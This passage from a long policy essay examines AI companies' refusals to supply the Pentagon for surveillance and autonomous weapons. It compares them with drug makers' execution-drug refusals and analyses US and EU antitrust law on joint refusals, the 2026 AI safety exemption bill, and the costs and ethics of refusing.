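The 2025 figure comes from Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reports 153 executions since 2022, and subtracting those before 2026 gives the 2026 figure.

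Drug makers' refusals did not cause most of the long decline in executions, which peaked at 98 in 1999 and had already halved by 2010. Juries had also become much less willing to impose death sentences. Courts handed down more than 300 a year in the mid-1990s but 22 in 2025, according to JURIST's *US juries increasingly rejecting death penalty* (2025). Because prisoners often wait 20 years or more to be executed, a fall in sentences reduces executions much later. The pandemic explains much of the low number of executions in 2021.

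Drug shortages probably contributed to the fall in executions from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, when states were searching for drugs and courts were halting executions to examine the new ones. The effects of the shortages and the litigation are hard to separate, since many of the court cases arose only because states had changed drugs.

The later rise in executions happened while the companies' restrictions were still in force. Florida's executions rose from one in 2024 to 19 in 2025, accounting for 18 of the national increase of 22. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) attributes the increase to Florida's governor, who sets the execution dates. The state evidently had enough drugs, and the refusals did not slow it down.

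Individual states show the effect of drug supply better than the national total of executions. Texas and Florida found substitutes early and kept executing people, while South Carolina went 13 years without an execution and Louisiana went 15. Drug shortages were a major reason for both pauses. In other states, executions stopped for political reasons. California's governor suspended them in 2019, so more drugs would have made no difference.

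### What makes a refusal last

Hospira and Lundbeck had an immediate effect because each was the only approved American source of its drug. Once the states could choose among many small pharmacies, even a refusal by the entire pharmaceutical industry wasn't enough to constrain them. The leading AI companies are between these two cases, because there are few of them but a government can also use dozens of weaker models for ordinary text work.

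Publicity helped limit the supply of execution drugs as long as people could find out who the suppliers were. Compounding pharmacies withdrew when their names came out, and secrecy laws removed the risk of being named. AI companies announce many of their government deals, so the public usually knows who the supplier is, but not what the government does with the model on a classified network.

Legal support also made the refusals more durable. South Africa could buy French fighters until the UN embargo became mandatory, and the EU's rule kept European drug companies from undercutting one another's refusals. American courts were less consistent. In 2018 a Nevada judge halted an execution after the drug maker Alvogen accused the state of obtaining its midazolam by deception. A year earlier, the distributor McKesson had sued Arkansas over another drug, but the state's supreme court allowed the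 executions, and Arkansas carried out four in eight days. No comparable law supports an AI company that refuses the Pentagon.

The drug makers could also withhold medicines that states needed for patients, which were more valuable than a supply of drugs for executions. In 2013 Missouri planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, an anesthetic that American hospitals used about 50 million times a year and got mostly from Europe. Doctors warned that the EU might restrict exports of the drug, and the governor called off the execution. Ohio's governor has delayed executions since 2019, saying that drug makers might stop selling the state medicines for its patients. In 2025 he was still waiting for the legislature to adopt a new method, according to Death Penalty Focus' *The US is on track to execute more people this year*.

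In both states, the threat to permitted uses achieved more than the ban on use in executions. This matches the earlier cloud example, where only a total refusal worked. But the threat was credible because hospitals had no good replacement for propofol, while most of the Pentagon could switch from Claude to ChatGPT.

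## Whether a joint refusal is lawful under competition law

Under US law, a company may usually refuse a customer for any reason. Each drug maker that kept its products out of executions could rely on that freedom. Agreeing with rivals to refuse a customer is legally much riskier. If the customer is the US government, the companies are refusing the same government that enforces the competition laws.

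### Refusing alone and refusing by agreement

A company's freedom to refuse alone goes back to *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919). Colgate, a soap maker, stopped supplying dealers who sold below its recommended prices. The Supreme Court held that a private company may choose its customers, and may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell, unless it is trying to create or keep a monopoly. Anthropic's usage restrictions fall well within this rule.

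Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints.

Courts apply the *per se rule* to some agreements, which makes the agreement illegal whatever its effects or motives. Price fixing is the standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreements between competitors to limit output usually fall under the same rule.

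For most other agreements, courts apply the *rule of reason* and look at the actual effects. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition, often by showing that the companies have market power. The companies can reply that their agreement also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

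Under either rule, a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses, and since 1990 so can the federal government when it is the injured buyer. Suppose a joint refusal forces the Pentagon to spend an extra $100 million on a substitute. If the companies lost in court, they would owe $300 million, and the government could collect all of it from one of them, which couldn't make the others pay a share. The $300 million is more than the full value of Anthropic's main Pentagon contract. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se violations as crimes.

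### How courts recognize an agreement

Several companies can refuse the same customer without agreeing to do so. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a suburban cinema near Baltimore asked the major film distributors for new releases, and they all refused. Each had its own reason to refuse, because downtown cinemas earned more. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the distributors and explained that parallel behavior is not in itself an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court added that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement. Otherwise, it is dismissed before the plaintiff can demand internal documents.

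Plaintiffs therefore look for meetings, messages, or conduct that would have made no sense for a company acting alone. Evidence of such conduct is a problem for AI companies in the assurance game described earlier, where each company refuses only because it expects the others to refuse, as a member of a conspiracy would. A company that keeps refusing after its rivals have signed, as Anthropic did, has good evidence that it acted alone.

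Public statements can count as evidence too. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked each for the same terms. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had ever discussed it, because each went along with the invitation knowing that the others had received it too. Even an invitation that nobody accepts can lead to charges. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, charged the coupon printer Valassis with inviting a rival to collude during a call with investors. An AI company can safely announce that it won't sell for a certain use, but announcing that it will refuse if its rivals do is much riskier.

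A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026, may test how far AI companies can lawfully coordinate. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs rely mainly on an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on September 12, calling for a coordinated slowdown, and on the responses of leaders at the other three companies, who publicly agreed with it that day. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may lobby for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

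The complaint looks weak if it rests only on the public responses, since endorsing an essay doesn't commit a company to any date or limit. But the plaintiffs sued within six days, which suggests that companies announcing shared red lines could quickly face a lawsuit.

### Lawyers who refused to work for a government

The most important precedent for a joint refusal to supply a government is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). In the early 1980s, the District of Columbia paid private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it to defend people who couldn't afford a lawyer. About 100 lawyers did most of the work. They campaigned for at least $35 an hour, but a bill to raise the rates failed even though everyone seemed to support it.

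In 1983 the lawyers agreed to take no new cases until their pay rose. The District's criminal courts nearly collapsed within two weeks, and its government gave in. The FTC then charged the lawyers with an illegal boycott.

An appeals court accepted that the boycott was a "classic restraint of trade". But it thought the boycott also carried a political message that deserved some First Amendment protection, so the FTC should first have to prove that the lawyers had market power.

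The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the lawyers had fixed a price and withheld their services until they got it, which was illegal per se. Their aim of changing the law did not exempt them. When companies lobby for a law that limits competition, the government imposes the limit, but here the lawyers had imposed it themselves to put pressure on the government. Free speech didn't protect them either, because nearly every boycott expresses a message, and an exception for those that do would leave few boycotts subject to the rule.

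All nine justices agreed that the First Amendment didn't automatically protect the boycott, but three objected to condemning it without looking at its effects. Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, wanted the FTC to prove market power. Justice Harry Blackmun thought the lawyers had no market power, because the District could have ordered them to take the cases. AI companies could try Blackmun's argument, since Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, but it comes from a dissent and so doesn't bind courts.

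### Boycotts without a financial motive

Stevens, who had also written the opinion in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), contrasted the lawyers with the boycotters in that case. Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, had stopped shopping at white-owned stores to demand desegregation and equal treatment. The merchants won more than $1 million in the state courts. The Supreme Court overturned the award because the Constitution protects a nonviolent political boycott. The lawyers, unlike the residents, wanted higher pay for themselves.

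In *Missouri v. NOW* (1980), the National Organization for Women had tried to pressure state governments by urging groups not to hold conventions in states that hadn't ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Missouri sued under the Sherman Act because its hotels and restaurants were losing business. A federal appeals court ruled for the organization because it found that Congress hadn't meant the Act to cover political boycotts of this kind.

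AI companies that jointly refused to provide AI for mass surveillance would have a motive like these boycotters', since they would give up revenue and would not be seeking a better price. But like the lawyers, they are competitors who would be withholding their own product from a customer, whereas the Port Gibson residents and the convention organizers were buyers.

No Supreme Court decision clearly protects competitors that jointly refuse to sell on moral grounds. A 1982 case suggests that an unselfish motive may not be enough. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, an American dockworkers' union refused to unload Soviet goods. The workers wanted nothing for themselves, but the Supreme Court held that their refusal violated labor law and that free speech didn't excuse it. The importer that sued had also brought a Sherman Act claim, which an appeals court had rejected. The AI companies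 could cite the appeals court's ruling, although they are businesses and not a union.

### Would safety count as a defense?

AI companies accused of a joint refusal would first try to avoid the per se rule, and two Supreme Court decisions would help them. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office supply store. The Court refused to apply the per se rule unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something the store needed to compete. A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court noted that the boycotts it condemned automatically were generally attempts to stop a customer or supplier from dealing with a competitor. A joint ban on surveillance uses wouldn't do that, but the government could still argue that the companies had agreed to limit output, as Felstead expects plaintiffs to argue about a joint pause in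 AI development.

Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have trouble justifying a joint refusal on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' ethics code banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public.

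The Indiana dentists also lost. They had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers because they feared the insurers would use them to make poor decisions about treatment. The Court wouldn't let suppliers withhold something a customer wants on the grounds that the customer would use it badly. AI companies that refuse the Pentagon because they fear what it will do with their models would be making much the same argument.

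A defense based on product quality might do better. Companies could say that their current models aren't reliable enough to select targets and that a common limit protects buyers' trust in the technology. This defense fits the objection to fully autonomous weapons but not the objection to surveillance, where Amodei worries that the technology works too well.

A joint refusal is legally weakest when it would constrain the government most. If the government can easily buy an adequate substitute, the companies' agreement does little harm to competition and should have a good chance under the rule of reason. If it can't, the companies plainly have market power, which makes the agreement harder to defend.

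European law leaves more room for public-interest arguments. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those whose benefits reach consumers if the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice also accepted a Dutch bar association's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the ban was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. Later rulings have kept the *Wouters* exception narrow. It applies mostly to bodies that regulate a profession or a sport, and since 2023 the Court has said it doesn't cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. An agreement among AI companies simply not to sell to a government might be one of these. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat voluntary standards that pursue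 goals such as human rights more favorably, if the standards are open and companies remain free to go beyond them.

### How US agencies have treated refusals based on values

Since 2025, US government agencies have taken a hard line on companies that coordinate their refusals for political or ethical reasons. The main cases concern advertising. Large advertising agencies buy space for their clients, and from 2018 they worked through trade groups, including the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), on common rules about where advertisements shouldn't appear.

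In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed Omnicom, the third-largest buyer of advertising space, to acquire the fourth-largest for $13.5 billion, on conditions lasting ten years. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) lists four bans. Omnicom may not steer clients' money toward or away from publishers because of their political views, refuse a client's request to advertise with a publisher for that reason, turn away clients because of their views, or use political exclusion lists. Clients may still choose for themselves where to advertise.

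The FTC justified the conditions on the economic ground that agencies refusing together don't lose business to one another. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained that industry groups and activists could this way escape the cost of refusing alone. AI companies might want a joint refusal for the same reason, so their willingness to give up revenue may not persuade the FTC.

The bans apply to Omnicom even when it acts alone. *Colgate* would normally protect much of that conduct, but Omnicom accepted the bans to get approval for a merger. An AI company that wanted to buy a rival could face similar demands.

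The final order, in September 2025, added a compliance monitor. It also extended the ban to opinions about whether news reporting is true, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, objected in *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the FTC had ignored more likely ways for the merger to harm competition.

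In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding on a "Brand Safety Floor", a common standard under which websites containing misinformation risked losing advertising. The FTC argued that agencies should compete over such standards. All three settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. After Havas also settled, all six of the largest agencies were under FTC orders.

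Investors have faced similar claims. Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, alleging that the firms had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production, partly for the sake of the climate. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a brief supporting the states.

The advertising settlements show what regulators will challenge, but they don't settle the law, because no court had to decide whether the advertising agencies had broken it. The alleged boycotters won the main advertising case that a judge did decide, in which Elon Musk's X sued GARM's parent organization and advertisers including Mars and CVS Health. A federal judge in Dallas dismissed the suit in March 2026 because X hadn't shown a harm of the kind antitrust law covers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*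 (2026). According to a passage quoted by one defendant's law firm, Simpson Thacher (2026), X complained only that its customers had together chosen its competitors.

AI companies couldn't count on the same result. The Pentagon would be a buyer with fewer suppliers, which is a much more familiar kind of antitrust injury than X's loss of customers.

### Lawful ways to act together

Companies that share an objection can still cooperate in several ways.

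| Route | What the companies could do | Whose agreement they need |
|---|---|---|
| Joint lobbying | Ask Congress to ban a use for every vendor | Nobody's, though Congress has to pass the law |
| Open technical standard | Define terms and tests that each company may adopt | Nobody's |
| Agency review letter | Find out whether an agency intends to sue | The Justice Department or the FTC |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Coordinate under official supervision | The sponsoring agency and the attorney general |
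| Statutory exemption | Refuse together within set limits | Congress and normally the president |

Since a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying, even by companies with selfish motives. AI companies could draft a surveillance bill together and pay for a campaign to pass it. But under the ruling in the trial lawyers' case, they couldn't agree to stop supplying the government until the bill passed.

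A technical standard could define "human control" of a weapon or set a test for targeting errors. Congress reduced the legal risk for standards organizations in 2004, but not for the companies that take part in them. Those companies can be liable if they abuse the process, as makers of steel electrical conduit found after they packed a meeting to vote down plastic conduit. The FTC may also object to a standard that companies agree to follow, as it did with the Brand Safety Floor. A standard that any company may ignore is the safest legally, but it can't stop a willing vendor from selling.

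The Justice Department will review a proposed agreement and write a letter stating whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC has a similar procedure. These letters don't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. In late 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to Just Security, so companies have less general guidance than before. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to protect cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity.

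The Defense Production Act also lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense, and companies that follow such an agreement get a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

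A review letter and a voluntary agreement would both require the administration to approve a refusal aimed at itself. It might approve the refusal of a use it didn't want anyway, but it would be very unlikely to approve the refusal of a use it was demanding.

Competition law poses little obstacle when American companies jointly refuse to sell to a foreign government, because the Sherman Act generally doesn't cover export agreements that harm only foreign buyers. The US government might also be glad to help.

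### The 2026 bill on AI safety agreements

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would exempt some AI agreements from antitrust law. The House version had nine cosponsors from both parties, according to the physics organization AIP. The bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, deployment or use of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. They would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division first, but they wouldn't need approval. If sued, they would have to prove their good faith and purpose.

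The bill's listed risks include theft by hostile countries, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control. Surveillance of citizens is not on the list. An autonomous weapon might qualify if its operators couldn't reliably control it or switch it off. The list also includes offensive cyber weapons, with no exception for American ones. The bill could therefore protect a joint refusal to support offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic was willing to support, but not a joint refusal to support mass surveillance.

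A refusal aimed at the Pentagon would remain risky even for a listed use, because the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. The administration would presumably argue that denying the best models to American forces helps hostile countries.

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. The idea became more controversial after Amodei's September essay asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. In October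 the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Most antitrust specialists also prefer something short of an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of experts about agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. The most common answer was that Congress shouldn't create an exemption but guidance from the agencies would help. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids courts from weighing safety against competition at all. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer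 Evan Miller argued that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI's Sam Altman likewise said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

Scholars have written mostly about agreements on safety research and the pace of development, which the government might welcome, and much less about agreements to refuse the government itself. Felstead points out that the commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a joint pause more likely to hold also give a plaintiff proof of an agreement. The same applies to a joint refusal. He thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require the restraint, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. A law against the use the companies object to would have the same advantage, and they wouldn't need to agree on anything.

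## What a refusal achieves when the government can get round it

A company may lawfully refuse on its own, but its refusal will rarely stop a government that has other suppliers. The refusal can still delay the government, make its plans harder or more expensive to carry out, draw attention to what officials want, or help other vendors get stricter terms. The 2026 dispute offers some evidence on all four.

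### Delay

The phase-out of Claude held up a lot of government work outside the Pentagon. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, told teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude and asked employees to work out what depended on it. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June agencies were asking for Anthropic's newest model, but the White House had not said whether they could use it.

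Anthropic permitted all of this work and had offered to keep supporting it. The delays came from the government's decision to remove Claude, so they are weak evidence of what a refusal achieves when the customer buys the forbidden use elsewhere.

It is much less clear that the refusal delayed mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in either, so there may have been nothing to delay. If he was wrong, the refusal probably delayed any use that needed a frontier model on a classified network by three to five months at most, which is how long the Pentagon's technology chief said it took to get rival models into Maven. Analysts working with purchased data on unclassified networks already had Gemini.

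The restrictions may have had more effect before the dispute over them began. Claude reached classified networks in late 2024 and was still the only frontier model there in February 2026. If the Pentagon honored the two bans, it went more than a year without a frontier model it could use for those purposes on classified data. But Anthropic couldn't check whether the Pentagon honored them, and there is no public evidence that officials wanted to use Claude for those purposes then.

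### What the refusal cost each side

| Who paid | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A two-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million | Hegseth canceled it |
| Anthropic | Work for the Food and Drug Administration | A partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model |
| Anthropic | Half or more of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars in total for 2026 | The company's forecast if all the penalties took effect |
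| Other contractors | Finding and replacing Claude in their products | Trade associations' court brief |
| The Pentagon | About seven months of migration and retraining | Officials' accounts |

Losing a contract is the ordinary result of refusing a customer, and Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon's. At $100 million a year, it was worth less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue the company reported in February. The forecast loss from the blacklisting was much larger. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

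How much of the forecast loss occurred is uncertain. The California court blocked many of the penalties on March 26. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit left the other designation in force, describing the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

Contractors that had refused nothing also had extra work. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains that companies use Claude to write code for many other products, and often can't tell afterward which lines it wrote. A contractor therefore had to check whether it had sold Claude to the Pentagon, and also whether Claude had helped make anything it used to perform a Pentagon contract.

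Anthropic gained some customers. At the end of February, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. But free downloads bring in little money by themselves, and Claude was already gaining users after a Super Bowl advertisement. The evidence that Anthropic gained staff is weaker. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over its Pentagon deal, but one resignation doesn't show that engineers preferred to work for Anthropic.

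### Why people believe a costly refusal

Refusing a valuable contract is more convincing evidence that a company opposes mass surveillance than saying so, because a company that didn't mean it would usually take the money. Economists call this *costly signaling*. In Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*, employers judge a worker's ability partly by whether the worker has a degree, because less able workers find it harder to earn one.

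Suppose refusing costs a company *c* and improves its reputation by an amount worth *r*. A sincere company also thinks supplying the forbidden use would be as bad as losing *d*. It refuses when *c* − *r* is less than *d*, while an insincere company refuses only when *c* is less than *r*. The table assumes that *d* is 8.

| Cost of refusing (*c*) | Gain in reputation (*r*) | Sincere company | Insincere company |
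|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | Refuses | Supplies |
| 10 | 12 | Refuses | Supplies nothing either, for the publicity |
| 20 | 4 | Supplies | Supplies |

Outsiders can tell from a company's decision whether it is sincere only when refusing would do it moderate harm, as in the top row. If refusing is good publicity, sincere and insincere companies both refuse. If the penalty is severe enough, even a sincere company gives in, so OpenAI's and Google's contracts don't prove that their stated objections were insincere.

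Anthropic's refusal was a fairly strong signal because Hegseth had named the penalties on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused. But Amodei may have thought that Hegseth was bluffing or that the courts would step in, which would have made refusing seem less risky. Giving in would also have put an unusual amount of the company's reputation at risk. Anthropic told the California court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and customers and employees who had chosen it for its caution might have left.

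Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence about weapons than about surveillance. The company knows how often Claude makes mistakes and earns money by selling it, so its refusal to let Claude select targets on its own is good evidence that the model isn't reliable enough. It has no comparable knowledge of whether the government should analyze citizens' data, so its refusal to allow that shows only how strongly its leaders object.

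Anthropic made a similar argument in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) against the charge that it might sabotage military systems: "A real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's contract terms". In September, Judge Henderson agreed that the law on supply chain risks doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". But the majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon enough reason to doubt its reliability, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

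### What the public and Congress learned

Hegseth had already published his demand for "any lawful use" in January, but the dispute showed which limits he wouldn't accept. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is only his account, and a customer may reject a restriction on principle without planning to do what it forbids. Still, the memo pointed to a much more specific concern than mass surveillance in general. The lawsuits later made three months of the negotiators' emails public.

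Some members of Congress took up the same two subjects. In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance, killing without human authorization and launching nuclear weapons. It hasn't become law. In 2024, before the dispute, the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't pass it.

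Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth in March and again on July 6. In the second letter, Warren (2026) asked for the full terms of the eight May agreements and whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic hadn't. She also asked whether the Pentagon used AI to analyze bulk data about Americans, whether the contracts allowed incidental surveillance, and whether the department planned to change its policy requiring human judgment over the use of force. Before the dispute, few people outside the negotiations would have known to ask about such clauses, though a refusal can't make the government answer.

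By April, retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google had backed Anthropic in its lawsuits. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, says it filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit case.

But many of these supporters objected to the punishment without necessarily defending the two bans. The trade associations wanted to protect ordinary commercial contracts, and the courts ruled on free speech, fair procedure and the meaning of "supply chain risk". Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI to assemble purchased data about Americans. The government's harsh punishment of Anthropic drew far more attention to the dispute, but much of that attention went to the punishment.

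### Did other vendors get better terms?

OpenAI is the best example of a vendor that may have got stricter terms because another vendor refused. It added its limit on domestic surveillance three days after signing its Pentagon contract, when people were already comparing that contract with the terms Anthropic had refused. The original agreement would presumably have included this wording if OpenAI had insisted on it. The public comparison probably helped OpenAI ask for the change and gave the Pentagon a reason to agree.

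The value of the change is disputed. In the leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", although he was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer. xAI and Google aren't known to have won stronger safeguards. The limit that officials described for the NSA in May is better evidence that a refusal can affect terms, but the agency had no ready substitute.

The refusal may also have made later refusals harder. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment whenever they turn down a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent reported that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The industry group CCIA reached a similar view in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision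 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

A company that fears this treatment could accept the government's terms or avoid government work. TechNet and the other associations expect some technology firms to reconsider whether federal contracts are worth the risk. If the cautious firms leave, the government will have fewer vendors to choose from, but it will also face less restriction.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

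Companies and their employees often defend harmful work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. The full argument is that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse, and that supplying a model makes nothing worse if the government would get an equally good one elsewhere. Refusing would then cost the company money and help nobody.

Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the loss caused by any single bandit, yet the villagers lose their whole lunch. Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's small share of the harm instead of treating it as zero.

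A small chance of preventing harm should count in the same way. Suppose a government has four possible suppliers, and three of them each refuse independently with probability 0.5. The fourth supplier's refusal then has a 12.5% chance of blocking the use, since the other three must all refuse as well. If the harm is serious enough, that chance of preventing it can outweigh the value of a contract. Anthropic's chance was much lower, because xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms three days before Amodei's public refusal.

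The bean example also differs from a contract that another supplier can take over completely. If one bandit stays home, the villagers keep 100 beans between them, but they lose everything if another bandit takes his place. When a supplier can be replaced like this, its refusal reduces the harm only if the replacement is slower or less capable. A few months' delay would matter a lot if a harmful program were ready to start, but the evidence for such a delay in 2026 is weak.

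Sometimes the replacement is worse for the victims. In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do the work faster. Judged only by its results, declining is a mistake. Williams thought this judgment left out something important, which is that taking the job would require George to act against the convictions he had built his life around.

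Other philosophers have argued that people can be responsible for harms they couldn't have prevented. Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone changes nothing. Otherwise, if three vendors supplied a harmful program that any one of them could have supported alone, each could point to the other two and none would be to blame. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz gave the example of the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which a single crew made almost no difference to the destruction but still took part in it.

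This gives a company a reason to refuse even when it expects to achieve nothing. Glover was wary of making such a rule absolute, because people can keep themselves blameless in ways that harm others. The rule also doesn't define what counts as participation. Anthropic refused two uses but allowed offensive cyber operations, and it was willing to keep Claude running for a military at war with Iran.

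### The case against refusing

Critics can accept that Anthropic was sincere and still think its refusal made things worse. One worry is that a less careful company will take its place. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. xAI appears to have asked for fewer limits than Anthropic. OpenAI accepted looser contract language but says it controls its own filters, whereas Anthropic relied on a promise it couldn't check. If those filters work, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with a vendor that has weaker rules but some ability to enforce them.

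Critics also worry that a company loses its influence when it leaves. Anthropic had less influence to lose than the Pentagon's wide use of its models suggests, since it had no control over models already in service. It did give up the chance to shape the next versions the Pentagon would use, and its staff lost regular contact with officials. Both could have mattered in many small decisions that outsiders never hear about.

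But Anthropic kept some influence with parts of the government. On April 17, seven weeks after Trump's ban, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials. Agencies wanted the model badly enough to keep talking to the company. A vendor with a weaker product would probably not have been invited, so Anthropic's experience is a poor guide for smaller companies.

The most serious worry is that a refusal leads the government to build systems that no vendor can interrupt. The Pentagon has since moved to using several vendors at once. AFPI considers this an improvement. It argues that officials accountable to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars, and that a vendor able to withhold technology is an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

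The refusal probably sped this up, but Hegseth's January memorandum had already called for replaceable components. A company that accepted his terms to preserve its leverage would still have lost some of it every month as rivals gained access to classified networks. It would also have signed away the right to use that leverage against the two uses it objected to.
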